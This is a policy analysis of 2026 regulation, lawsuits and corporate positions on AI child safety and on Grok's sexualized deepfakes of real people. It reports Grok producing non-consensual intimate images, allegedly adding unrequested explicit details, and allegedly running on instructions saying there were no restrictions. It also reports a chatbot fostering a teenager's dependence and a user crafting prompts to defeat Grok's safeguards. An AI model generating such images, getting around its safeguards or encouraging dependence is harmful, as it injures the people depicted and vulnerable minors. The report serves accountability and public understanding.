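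In the letter, OpenAI emphasized memory, calling it "integral" to a safe experience for teenagers because it helps ChatGPT recognize worrying patterns. This is not a very persuasive reason to loosen the memory rule, since the law already lets companies use information needed for a child's safety. OpenAI's other reason, that memory helps with long school projects, is better. The Raine family's lawsuit, by contrast, lists memory among ChatGPT's faults.

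The company announced its support on 31 August, shortly before the bill passed. In *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, O'Leary (2026) wrote that nearly nine in ten teenage users turned to ChatGPT each week for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. Those categories are broad enough to include almost any question, and the figure doesn't show how many of these teenagers also confided in the chatbot. O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, had also signed the January filing for the coalition.

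The Senate approved the Assembly's changes 39–0 the same day. Senator Steve Padilla's office called the bill the most comprehensive protection in the United States for children who use chatbots in *A Victory for Children*. Newsom signed it on 10 September along with other children's bills, including one on addictive social media, as LAist reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026).

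### The measure and the law compared

| | January ballot measure | SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|
| Age assurance | The company's own estimate, a device or app-store signal, or verification | Device or app-store signals with a legal fallback, or child protections for everyone |
| Simulated romance | Restricted if explicit or damaging to real relationships | Reasonable measures required against any romantic interest in a child |
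| Time limits and memory | Parents can set them | Restricted by default, with an exception on memory for ages 16 and 17 |
| Audits | Every year, with the full report sent to the attorney general | Every two years from 2029, with a summary sent to the attorney general |
| Lawsuits by families | None over the new duties | Actual damages for breaches of the main protections |
| Enforcement by the state | Attorney general only | Attorney general and some local prosecutors |
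| Later changes | Two-thirds vote, and only to further the measure's purposes | Ordinary majority |

OpenAI achieved its most important aim, which was to keep ChatGPT available to teenagers. SB 1119 requires companies to take reasonable measures, as the ballot measure did, and leaves out the stricter test in AB 1064, which ChatGPT probably could not have met. Like the ballot measure, it also bars families from using the Unfair Competition Law to enforce its rules, and it requires less frequent audits than OpenAI had already accepted.

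OpenAI got part of what it wanted on memory. The exception for older teenagers allows much of the experience the company described to Newsom, but younger ones start with memory off. O'Leary wrote in the letter that further study would offer "opportunities to improve key provisions", so OpenAI may well ask for changes before the rules begin.

It lost on lawsuits and on the two-thirds rule. Families gained a right to sue that the measure would have denied them. Legislators can strengthen the law by a majority vote, but they can also weaken it that way, which the measure would have made harder. In February, critics had asked legislators to use the measure as a starting point for something more thorough, and on these two points they largely succeeded.

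SB 1119 also gives less weight to age prediction, which the ballot measure would have written into law. Under the bill, Apple, Google and other companies that run operating systems and app stores will supply much of the information about which users are children.

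## Regulators and courts on Grok after Davos, January to December 2026

SB 1119 covers what chatbots do with the children who use them, so it barely applied to the pictures that Grok's users had made of other people, which regulators and courts dealt with separately. The European Commission's investigation of X was still open in early December 2026, and Ofcom had made no findings in its own investigation by mid-October. The EU had meanwhile banned nudification tools, but the ban does not cover many of the bikini pictures that caused the scandal. The main question in several lawsuits was who is responsible for an image that a user requests, a company's software makes and a platform publishes.

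### The European Commission's investigation

The European Commission opened its case under the Digital Services Act on 26 January because it thought X might not have properly assessed the risks of Grok's image features before releasing them in Europe, according to *Collateral Damage*, a May analysis by the campaign group Privacy International.

X has produced three annual risk reports, and none mentions Grok. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) examines the legal and technical links between the two services and argues that X should have covered Grok in the reports because it is either part of X or a system related to it. The argument is strongest for Grok's account on X, which took requests and published the results in X's threads. X could more easily argue that Grok's separate app and website are a different service.

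The reports also treat protecting minors mainly as a matter of age checks and platform access. One calls CSAM a "highly adversarial area" but classes its spread as a "low risk item". Lehane's list at Davos was similarly limited to children who use the product.

Grok had been answering posts on X well before X launched the editing button in late December, and watchdog groups had warned xAI about its image generator in August 2025. The button itself was too new for any annual report to have assessed.

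Vergnolle sees the case as an easy test of the law because nobody disputes that CSAM is illegal. It is probably harder than that, because the Commission has to show that X managed its risks badly as well as that some images were illegal. Vergnolle also notes that the US administration is pressing Europe to enforce the Digital Services Act less. The Commission's order that X keep its documents about Grok expires at the end of 2026, so the Commission may need to extend it.

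### The EU ban on nudification tools

Members of the European Parliament proposed the ban after nudification apps had been spreading for years. According to *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026), Grok probably drew more public attention to the problem than any of those apps. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, added the ban to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists the AI practices the EU forbids outright. The ban began to apply on 2 December.

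The ban's legal basis is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonize national laws to support the single market. The ban therefore mainly regulates which products companies can offer. National criminal laws on making and sharing such images still apply.

Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the operative text. It covers AI systems that generate or manipulate:

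- realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent
- CSAM, as an existing EU directive defines it, unless national law provides a defence, for example for police work

No company can offer a system intended for either purpose. The ban also applies to general image generators and chatbots if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Under this test, unlike the one in California's AB 1064, a company's precautions affect whether the ban applies.

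The regulation lists examples of safeguards, including filtering requests and results, training a model to refuse, cleaning the training data and monitoring for abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Competitors' products are relevant because they help show what the state of the art is. Grok did poorly against its rivals in the Reuters tests of January, so xAI could not easily have called its safeguards state of the art then. But the ban did not yet apply, and xAI has since changed the product.

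OpenAI has to meet the same standard. Köver cites OpenAI's and Google's blocks on prompts as examples of a safeguard, but adds that users can get around them. The regulation also requires companies to correct misuse that they observe or that others report.

The ban's largest gap is swimwear. The regulation defines intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. It expressly excludes realistic, partly nude pictures that show none of these and no sexually explicit activity. A company could therefore let users depict a real woman in an ordinary bikini without breaking the ban. Images showing her in fully transparent clothing would probably be banned. Nobody has measured what share of Grok's January images the ban would have covered.

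The drafters drew the line there to allow uses such as trying on clothes virtually, and they defended the ban as a narrow limit on free expression. But many of the women in Grok's pictures had objected to exactly this kind of image.

The ban on using these systems is narrower still, applying only to a "deployer" who sets out to make the prohibited material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. If that definition applies here, most of the people who typed requests to Grok could be held liable only under other laws, such as national criminal law.

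Anyone can download an open model and remove its safeguards. Köver explains that a person who does this becomes responsible for the altered system as if it were a new one. That protects the original developer from blame for every later misuse, as the civil-society group AlgorithmWatch had urged. It also means that authorities have to find people who may be anonymous.

### Enforcing the ban

National authorities and the European Commission's AI Office share enforcement. Germany assigned its part to the Federal Network Agency, which received more than 40 new posts for its AI duties. According to the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, people can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

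The maximum fine is the higher of those two figures for most companies, but Jarovsky points out that it is the lower one for small and medium-sized companies. A nudification site with a turnover of €1 million could therefore be fined at most €70,000. That may not deter an operator who expects to make more than that before being caught.

On the day the ban took effect, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to question Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about how users find nudification apps through their services. This approach is sensible because those companies are much easier to reach than the people who run the apps. The Commission also published draft guidelines on the ban and invited comments until 8 January 2027.

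A day later, people in the EU could still open nine of the ten most popular nudification websites, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge any law, but the sites' owners had known the date since July.

For the October policy brief *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched about 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to deepfake pornography, including 46 women, or about one in six of the Parliament's female members. That total covers more than fake images. Eight women appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online, while pages about 22 members placed a nudification tool beside their biography or portrait.

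Shultz and colleagues argue that the EU's strongest duties apply to the largest platforms, although most of the harm occurs on small sites, many of them offshore. This partly answers Vergnolle, who doubts that adding new rules is better than enforcing the old ones. A new rule was useful for small nudification sites because the Digital Services Act's rules on systemic risk don't apply to them. Those rules did apply to X in January, so Vergnolle's doubt is well founded in that case.

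### Data-protection inquiries

In February Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the EU's lead privacy regulator for X, opened an inquiry under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The commission is examining whether X had a lawful basis for using people's data, built in protections from the start and assessed the likely impact beforehand. Britain's Information Commissioner opened an investigation into Grok the same month. Both investigations were under way in May, when Privacy International reviewed them.

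Privacy International thinks these cases led regulators to treat the problem as a possibly unlawful use of someone's data, rather than as harmful content that a platform should remove. A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data whether the altered version shows her naked or in a bikini, so data-protection law can cover pictures that the nudification ban leaves out. This approach may help victims more slowly, because regulators have to examine how a company processes data in general before they can order much.

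### Ofcom's investigation and the new British rules

Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom's case covers X but not xAI because the Online Safety Act applies to a chatbot only if it lets users interact with one another, works as a search service or produces pornography. On 17 February, Ofcom announced that it would test X and Grok until March using accounts and devices it controlled, according to a Digital Policy Alert timeline.

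On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed its investigation into X. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), accounts that had not proved their age could still view some age-restricted pornography on X, but only in specific conditions. The problem had no direct connection with the reports about Grok. X fixed it immediately when Ofcom raised it, and Ofcom then set aside its work on X's duties to keep harmful content away from children.

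Ofcom did not clear X of breaking those duties and said it might return to them. The case still covers CSAM and intimate images of adults, because both fall under the rules on illegal content. Concentrating on those rules is reasonable, since the January reports were mainly about illegal images. But nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had not reached even a provisional finding. If it does, X will be able to respond before any final decision. Ofcom aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

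Other British rules changed faster. Creating a non-consensual intimate image became an offence in February, and Parliament has also legislated against nudification tools, though the legislation still needed further steps before it could fully apply, according to Tech Times UK's *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026). In September Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Shultz and colleagues write that by October British and American rules both required such images to be removed within 48 hours, while EU law set no fixed deadline.

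A removal deadline would have helped people in January, when abusive images stayed on X for weeks. But it applies only after the harm is done, and usually only if the victim finds and reports the image.

### The French investigation and the Asian blocks

The French case is criminal, and prosecutors suspect more than poor safeguards. By March they suspected that Musk had encouraged the deepfake controversy to inflate X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites. Musk's posts during the surge and X's announcement of record engagement would fit that theory but don't prove it. Someone can joke about a trend and enjoy the traffic without having planned either, so prosecutors would need evidence of Musk's intent.

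Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok temporarily, according to Privacy International. The blocks were the quickest penalties xAI faced, coming within about two weeks of the first wave of images, and they required no finding that the company had broken the law. They are a weak remedy, though, because they cut off everyone in the country, including people who use Grok for ordinary questions, and give the people in the pictures no compensation or ruling.

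India issued X a takedown order and threatened to remove its safe harbour, which protects platforms from liability for what their users post. It fits poorly when the platform's own account posts an image made by its sister company's software.

### Lawsuits and laws in the United States

Section 230, a 1996 US federal statute, similarly protects websites from liability for content that someone else provides, but not for content they helped create. xAI could argue that the picture came from the user's words and photograph, but Grok supplied the altered body, which is what people object to. The plaintiffs seem to have the stronger argument, though courts have little experience applying the statute to generated images.

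Vergnolle recounts that plaintiffs have accused xAI of failing to implement "industry-standard guardrails" and of training Grok on CSAM. The first accusation depends on how xAI compares with other companies, and the Reuters tests are useful evidence on that point.

The second allegation, that xAI trained Grok on sexual images of children, is more serious and harder to prove. An image model can produce such images by combining what it learned from ordinary pictures of children with what it learned from adult pornography, so Grok's output wouldn't show that xAI had trained it on any. The plaintiffs would need evidence about the training data. If they had it, blaming users would not help xAI, because users don't choose that data.

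California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had likewise treated xAI as more than a host in his January letter. Congress has concentrated on removing images and compensating the people in them. The Take It Down Act of 2025 created the 48-hour removal rule, and the Senate's DEFIANCE Act would add a right to sue. Unlike the EU's ban, neither requires an image generator to have safeguards before its release.

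### Who answers for a generated image

Jess Asato, a Labour member of the British Parliament, had spent a year and a half campaigning for a ban on nudification apps. In January she publicly criticized Grok, and users responded by using it to make pictures of her in a bikini and a video in which men drugged her before a sexual assault. She says X repeatedly rejected complaints about the material and removed it only after a lawyer contacted the company.

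On 3 June Asato sued xAI in the High Court in London for misuse of private information and breach of data-protection law. *A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls the case the first high-profile British test of whether an AI developer is directly liable for what its tool generates. Asato argues that xAI is responsible even though other people wrote the prompts.

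The data-protection claim seems to fit better. A fabricated picture reveals nothing true about Asato's private life, so "private information" describes it poorly, but her photograph and likeness are personal data. Neither claim depends on nudity, which matters because the video reportedly showed none and might have fallen outside the EU's ban if she had lived there. Asato told WIRED that the issue was "the lack of consent."

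According to Tech Times UK, her lawyers allege that Grok sometimes added explicit or sexualized details the user had not requested. They also cite instructions that allegedly told the chatbot there were "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" and that it should "assume good intent". No court has tested these allegations. If they are true, they seriously weaken the claim that the user alone made the picture, because xAI would have written the instructions and its model would have added some of the abusive details.

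In July Asato asked for an order that xAI delete every copy of the images, stop using her data to train its systems and adopt "effective and permanent technical measures" to prevent more, according to Tech Times UK and Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*. Such measures could be hard to apply to one person. To block pictures of Asato alone, Grok would have to recognize her face in uploaded photographs, which means processing sensitive data about her and everyone else it checks. Refusing sexualized edits of all real people would be simpler and would protect more people. The court had not granted the order by late October. When Reuters reported on the request in July, xAI had filed no defence and did not immediately comment.

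On 14 July xAI argued the opposite position in a case of its own, suing a South Carolina man in a federal court in Texas for allegedly using Grok to generate CSAM in breach of its terms of service. Police had arrested him earlier in the year on charges of sexually exploiting minors. The company says he designed his prompts to defeat Grok's safeguards, and it wants damages and a permanent ban. *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the suit is thought to be the first by an AI company against a user over its own system's output.

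In January, X said that people who make illegal content with Grok should face the consequences, and the suit turns that position into a legal claim. The claim is reasonable, because someone who works to extract CSAM from a chatbot deserves most of the blame and a company should be able to enforce its terms. But xAI's contract with a user doesn't settle what xAI owes to the child in the picture, who never agreed to any terms.

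| Law or claim | Who answers | What for |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | The platform | Failing to assess and reduce the risks of its service |
| Online Safety Act | The platform | Failing to protect people in Britain from illegal content |
| EU nudification ban | The developer and some users | Offering a tool without adequate safeguards, or using one to make the material |
| Asato's claim | The developer | Misusing her private information and personal data |
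| xAI's suit | The user | Breaking the terms of service |

These answers can all be correct for the same picture. One court could order a user to pay xAI for breaking its terms, and another could order xAI to pay the person in the image. The disagreement is over whether a user's misconduct excuses the company. Under the EU's regulation, it largely does not. Companies are expected to guard against foreseeable ways around their safeguards that require no significant technical modification, and cleverly worded prompts would normally count. Under that test, xAI's account of how the man in South Carolina got past Grok's safeguards could also be evidence that they were too weak.

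### Grok's safeguards after January

Judging by the Reuters and WIRED tests, xAI's restrictions seem to have reduced the abuse but not ended it. After WIRED's June report, xAI removed the sexualized deepfakes of famous women that the magazine had found on Grok's website, according to IBTimes UK.

Some of those pictures may date from before the restrictions. But five months after the scandal, a journalist still had to point out material on xAI's own site, which suggests that the company was not searching it thoroughly for older pictures.

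X has become quicker at some moderation, and in October it met targets agreed with Ofcom for reviewing reports of suspect content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Those targets came from commitments on hate and terrorist material, so meeting them doesn't show how X now handles a complaint like Asato's. Ofcom's tests of Grok would be better evidence, but its October case page included no results from them.

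xAI had few people working on these problems before the scandal. The Washington Post reported in February, from internal documents, that Grok's safety team had consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. Vergnolle sets this against an estimated 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter, or one safety employee for every 28 to 42 million users. The ratio is rough, since the user figure is an outside estimate and X has moderators of its own. A small team can also do a great deal with good software. Still, two or three people could hardly have tested each new image feature, watched for abuse and answered the warnings that xAI received that August.

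## How AI companies presented themselves on child safety through 2026

At Davos in January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic criticized OpenAI over advertising rather than xAI, even though the Grok image scandal had made xAI easy to criticize. Over the following year, AI companies announced many protections for young users. Most of these protections continued plans that predated the scandal, and lawsuits and pending laws explain them better than the scandal does.

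### Attacks and replies in Davos week

OpenAI had just said it would put advertisements in ChatGPT. On 20 January, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Sources it was "interesting" that OpenAI had done so this early, and that perhaps it needed the revenue. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the next day that his company didn't have to "monetize a billion free users".

Lehane answered both on Thursday. He said that free access costs money and that he would happily discuss advertising every day with Google, which runs the world's biggest online advertising platform. He called Amodei's comments "elitist" and "undemocratic". Heath thought Lehane was engaging in some spin by presenting advertising as a democratic virtue. None of the quoted remarks mentioned children, although OpenAI could have pointed out that it was keeping ads off accounts it identified as teenagers'.

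Other speakers did bring up Grok. Arancha González Laya, a former Spanish foreign minister, cited it in a panel discussion to argue for clear rules. She said governments already knew that Grok let anyone "sexualize your children" and so should start with known dangers (GZERO Media, 2026).

Musk and Altman, who was not in Davos, argued on X. Musk wrote "Don't let your loved ones use ChatGPT," according to The Independent's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman clash over ChatGPT murder-suicide* (2026), in response to a post that linked ChatGPT to nine deaths, including a murder-suicide. Altman replied that OpenAI felt a "huge responsibility" to protect its users. He also brought up deaths linked to Autopilot, the driver-assistance system made by Musk's company Tesla, and criticized decisions about Grok. Firstpost's *‘Don’t let your loved ones use ChatGPT’* (2026) connects his criticism of Grok with its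 non-consensual sexual images.

OpenAI's chief executive criticized Musk over Grok, even though Lehane's published remarks on child safety did not mention it. Neither Musk nor OpenAI's chief executive was a disinterested critic. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* recounts that, in the same week, Musk was accusing OpenAI's leaders of fraud over its change from a charity, and OpenAI was accusing him of trying to slow it down for personal gain. Both men could point to real deaths or abuse, but neither used the exchange to explain what his own company would change.

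### What other companies did about minors

Character.AI, which makes chatbots for entertainment and companionship, took the most drastic step before the scandal when it limited users under 18 to two hours of chat a day in autumn 2025 and reduced the limit to zero by 25 November. According to *Toward Safer (and Sexier) Chatbots*, the company planned to enforce this with its own age-checking model and outside technology, and said it was responding to regulators, safety experts and parents. It also faced lawsuits, including one from a mother who says its chatbots pushed her son to kill himself. The American Bazaar reported that Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle lawsuits over mental health crises and suicides.

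Meta moved more slowly, promising in October 2025 that parents would be able to block particular AI characters or turn off private chats with all of them from early 2026. Fortune (2025) reported that parents would also get "insights" into what their children discussed, but not the full conversations. Parents could not turn off Meta's general AI assistant.

In late January 2026, before those controls were ready, Meta announced that it would temporarily stop teenagers from using its AI characters, though they could still use its assistant. The pause covered teen accounts and people who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's age-prediction software flagged as likely teenagers, according to Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters*.

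The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* (2026), an AP report, notes that the announcement came a week before Meta was due to stand trial in Los Angeles over its apps' harms to children. According to *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), a press release from the advocacy group Demand Progress, Reuters reported that month that Meta employees had warned that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls for the chatbots. If the employees were right, Meta's October promise reversed his earlier decision. In August, an order in New Mexico required Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers, including those on its chatbots, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

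The table compares the two companies with OpenAI and xAI.

| | Minors' access | How it identifies minors | Companion characters for minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | No open-ended chat since November 2025 | Its own age model and outside checks | Ended |
| Meta | AI assistant only, during the pause | Stated age and age prediction | Paused from early 2026 |
| OpenAI | Restricted ChatGPT from age 13 | Stated age, age prediction and, on appeal, Persona | No separate characters; limits on romance and dependence |
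| xAI | Grok from age 13 with a parent's permission | Stated age in the app, no check on the website | One restricted character, Good Rudi |

Lehane had promised "no companion bots for kids", but Character.AI and Meta were the companies that cut off teenagers' access to such bots, and Meta called its step temporary. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because ChatGPT is mainly a general assistant and Meta also kept its own assistant open to teenagers. Still, a teenager can treat a general assistant as a companion, as the Raine family says their son did.

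Google offers separate versions of Gemini for children under 13, teenagers and schools, each with its own protections. Anthropic's public contribution was mostly support for outside research. Its president, Daniela Amodei, said in May that the company would work with independent experts to make sure people build and use AI responsibly.

These announcements were about young users. Companies gave much less publicity to their rules on sexual images of real people, even when they had good results to report. In Reuters' January test, ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama all refused the requests that Grok carried out, which any of their makers could easily have advertised.

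### Common Sense Media's ratings

Common Sense Media rates chatbots by how risky they are for children and teenagers. Its testers pose as young users and try a product's features, preferably on accounts registered to minors with the protections on. They often repeat a prompt because a chatbot may answer differently each time. The group's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* sets out eight principles for judging the results, such as keeping children safe, supporting human relationships and using data responsibly.

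The assessors estimate how serious each harm would be and how often it is likely to happen, using a five-step scale for each. Together, the two scales determine one of five risk levels: Minimal, Low, Moderate, High or Unacceptable. A severe harm makes a product High Risk even if it is unlikely, and Unacceptable if it happens infrequently or more often. A harm with limited consequences can't raise the level above Moderate, however common it is. The overall rating isn't an average, so good homework help can't make up for bad answers about suicide.

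The assessors are strictest about what they call Red Lines, which include self-harm, eating disorders, and the sexual exploitation of minors, including fake images. A chatbot must recognize at least 95 percent of clear disclosures of a crisis, which is a demanding standard. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT for Teens fell below it on three of the five Red Lines. Some products respond much faster than ChatGPT. In the Institute's tests of mental health apps made for teenagers, an explicit disclosure led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes.

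The ratings below come mainly from Common Sense Media's assessments page, *Youth AI Safety Institute*. Tech & Learning's *Navigate AI with New Risk Assessments from Common Sense Media* reports the rating for companion apps.

| Product | Risk for children and teenagers |
|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | Moderate |
| Gemini (Google), versions for under-13s, teenagers and schools | High |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | High in October 2025, Unacceptable after the tests of summer 2026 |
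| Sora (OpenAI) | Unacceptable |
| Meta AI | Unacceptable |
| Grok (xAI) | Unacceptable |
| Character.AI and similar companion apps | Unacceptable |

The change in ChatGPT's rating doesn't prove that the product became more dangerous. Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT as a whole in October 2025 and separately rated its mental health support as Unacceptable in November. The 2026 assessment combined the two test plans, so the worse result now determines the overall rating.

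A severe harm quickly moves a product to the top risk level, so "Unacceptable" covers very different products. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* (2026) rates Grok Unacceptable on seven of eight principles and High on the eighth, data use. Even in Kids Mode, Grok produced sexually violent language and detailed explanations of dangerous ideas. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media called it "among the worst we've seen". ChatGPT, also rated Unacceptable, refused explicit sexual roleplay but often failed teenagers in a crisis. The rating is useful to a parent deciding whether to allow either product, but it is a poor measure of how the companies compare.

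Common Sense Media tested Grok's app, website and X account from November 2025, before the surge in images of undressed people, until 22 January 2026. On 15 January, after X had introduced new restrictions, testers could still easily make revealing deepfakes with a free account. The images added to an assessment that would have been harsh anyway because of failures in age checks, Kids Mode and the companion characters.

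On 5 May 2026 the organization moved this work into a larger body, the Youth AI Safety Institute, which it compared to a laboratory that crash-tests cars. The institute's starting budget was $20 million a year, according to a CNN report carried by KRDO. Common Sense Media (2026) named Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, Pinterest and several philanthropists among the funders. Funders have no say over the results, and their current employees cannot serve on the advisory board.

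The funding let OpenAI and Anthropic present themselves as open to outside scrutiny, but it carried some risk. Within months the Institute was urging OpenAI to stop marketing ChatGPT to teenagers. Common Sense Media had published its assessment of Claude before it launched the Institute, which makes it less likely that Claude's better rating was a favour to a funder.

### OpenAI's campaign beyond California

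On 19 January, the same day as his two appearances at Davos, Lehane published *How to Win as an AI Populist* (2026), an essay in OpenAI's policy newsletter. He described it as advice he had given, in a personal capacity, to candidates in that year's US midterm elections. One of its six "big ideas" included children's safety, and the essay mentioned neither Grok nor sexual images. He wanted the law to require companies to "verify a user's age" and called for time limits and "no companion bots for kids". He was making the same claim about companion bots to journalists in Davos, so the wording was clearly part of a prepared message.

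Lehane's other ideas were often bolder, such as guaranteed basic access to AI for every American and a new type of corporation in which the public would own about a third. Jones (2026), in *OpenAI lays out policy roadmap for US midterm elections*, called Lehane's proposals unusually detailed for an AI company and noted that OpenAI acted on one the next day by announcing the rollout of age prediction.

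Lehane also wanted protections for children to be part of "a single national overall AI safety standard". Such a standard could help children in states with no law of their own. It would also stop states from going further if Congress made it a maximum rather than a minimum, and the essay didn't say which he preferred. At the time, Representative Jay Obernolte was preparing a federal bill that would override state AI laws.

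In February, Demand Progress, which was campaigning against a federal override of state AI laws, accused OpenAI's co-founder of putting millions into an effort to "nullify state AI safeguards". One founder's political donations aren't company policy, and OpenAI was backing a state measure in California at the time. But a company can support a state law as a model for a national one and still want Congress to make the final decision.

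OpenAI took a similar approach to catastrophic risks. In April it supported SB 3444, an Illinois bill that would limit when people could sue the developers of the most advanced models over "critical harms". Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) lists the main terms:

- A critical harm meant an event that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people, property damage of $1 billion or more, or a weapon of mass destruction that someone developed with AI's help.
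- A developer qualified for protection only if it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports.
- The law would stop applying if Congress passed an overlapping one.

A suit over one teenager's death would fall far below these thresholds, so the bill would not have protected OpenAI from the Raines' suit. The bill does show that OpenAI's preference for limiting lawsuits went beyond child safety. The California ballot measure had likewise imposed duties on companies while denying families a right to sue over them. But in August, OpenAI supported SB 1119, which gives families a right to sue.

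In June, OpenAI took its message to the G7 summit in Évian, France. Lehane said youth safety would be Altman's top concern there, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* proposed an international institute for youth AI safety and nine principles for governments to adopt. Much of the proposal came from the California ballot measure: age estimation with safe defaults, yearly risk assessments, parental control over memory, data and time limits, a ban on targeted advertising, and independent audits.

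OpenAI's document no longer included the ban on companion bots, and now said that AI should support children's real-world relationships, "not replace them". The fifth principle covered grooming, exploitation and sexually exploitative content, but the document didn't specifically address fake sexual images of real people.

OpenAI also held an event in Paris on 15 June. In a recording published as OpenAI's *Youth Wellbeing in the Age of AI* (2026), Lehane named five measures as a baseline:

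- age assurance, with a version of the product designed for teenagers
- tools for parents
- no targeted advertising to children
- regular reminders that the chatbot is AI
- a way to alert family, experts or the police about dangerous conversations

This list describes OpenAI's products and proposals better than the one Lehane gave in January. He still overstated one protection, saying that when OpenAI isn't sure of a user's age, "we just default you to that automatically", meaning the teen version. But in the Institute's later tests, testers who wrote that they were 13 stayed on the adult version.

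Another speaker, Mathilde Cerioli, a neuroscientist at the research group everyone.AI, argued that reminders do little if a chatbot goes on acting like a friend. She described a chatbot that a teenager had called a best friend. It replied that an AI system couldn't experience friendship as humans do, but then said it truly enjoyed their conversations and would always be there. Cerioli also wanted separate rules for at least four age groups, since a single rule for everyone under 18 treats a small child and a seventeen-year-old alike.

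France's ambassador for digital affairs, Clara Chappaz, thought everything depended on age assurance, because a company can't adapt a product to children it hasn't identified. Afterwards Lehane interviewed Bruce Reed, who leads Common Sense Media's AI safety work. In OpenAI's *A Conversation with Common Sense Media's Bruce Reed about Youth Safety* (2026), Reed calls concern about children and AI "the most bipartisan issue in America" and warns companies against products that try to keep children hooked. Both discussions took place five months after the Grok scandal, but neither covered people who appear in sexual images without their consent.

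### Did the Grok scandal shape these positions?

Much of what the companies offered in 2026 predated the Grok scandal. OpenAI launched parental controls and announced its age-prediction plan in September 2025. Meta promised parental controls in October, and Character.AI closed its chats to minors in November. Common Sense Media filed a ballot measure in October, and OpenAI filed a competing one in December. In *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*, Curry (2025) attributed OpenAI's December rules for teenagers to pressure from lawmakers and bereaved parents.

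Some people had been using Grok to undress women in images since the summer of 2025, according to Common Sense Media. But the abuse became a worldwide scandal only around New Year, too late to have caused any of these measures.

For the measures that came afterwards, the table gives the reasons that the companies or reporters offered, or that the measure's own history suggests.

| Measure | Date in 2026 | Likely reasons |
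|---|---|---|
| Joint California ballot measure | 9 January | Two competing measures on the same ballot |
| Limits on Grok's image tools | 8 and 14 January | The Grok images |
| Wider rollout of age prediction | 20 January | The plan of September 2025; adult mode |
| Meta's pause on AI characters | Late January | Criticism of companion characters; a trial the following week |
| End of adult mode | March | Objections from investors, staff and advisers; a change of business strategy |
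| OpenAI's proposal for an international institute | June | The G7 meeting; the lessons of social media |
| ChatGPT for Teens | August | Deaths and lawsuits linked to ChatGPT |
| xAI's express ban on undressing real people | August | The Grok images |

The only changes clearly caused by the Grok scandal were xAI's own. AFP's report on adult mode and CNN's on the Youth AI Safety Institute mention the scandal as background, but neither gives it as the reason. CNN's report on the August launch of ChatGPT for Teens, carried by NBC Palm Springs as *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026), discussed deaths linked to ChatGPT. "Any one of these instances is too many," said OpenAI's Lauren Jonas.

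The companies announced age checks, parental controls and teen versions, which address the dangers described in the lawsuits over ChatGPT and Character.AI. If they had mainly been reacting to Grok, they would probably have announced stricter limits on photo editing, ways for victims to get images removed, or tests of how often their image tools refuse harmful requests. These choices are better evidence of the companies' motives than the lack of statements crediting the Grok scandal, because a company has little reason to admit that a competitor's scandal made it act.

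Lawsuits are therefore the best single explanation. OpenAI announced parental controls within about a week of the Raine suit, and Meta acted a week before its trial. Pending laws more directly explain the ballot measures and policy blueprints, since a company that expects regulation has good reason to propose its own version first.

Advertising and adult mode help explain age prediction, because OpenAI needed to know which users were adults for both. It introduced advertising the same week it rolled out age prediction more widely. But adult mode can't be the only reason for the system, because OpenAI planned age prediction before it promised erotica and kept it after shelving adult mode.

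The best evidence that the Grok scandal influenced OpenAI is the company's growing attention to CSAM. OpenAI included AI-generated abuse images in its February blueprint for India and devoted its Child Safety Blueprint to the subject in April. Both came after the scandal, which may well have made the subject more urgent. But OpenAI had already published a detailed account of its work against CSAM in September 2025, when its reports to NCMEC were rising steeply. The April blueprint also left out sexual images of adults.

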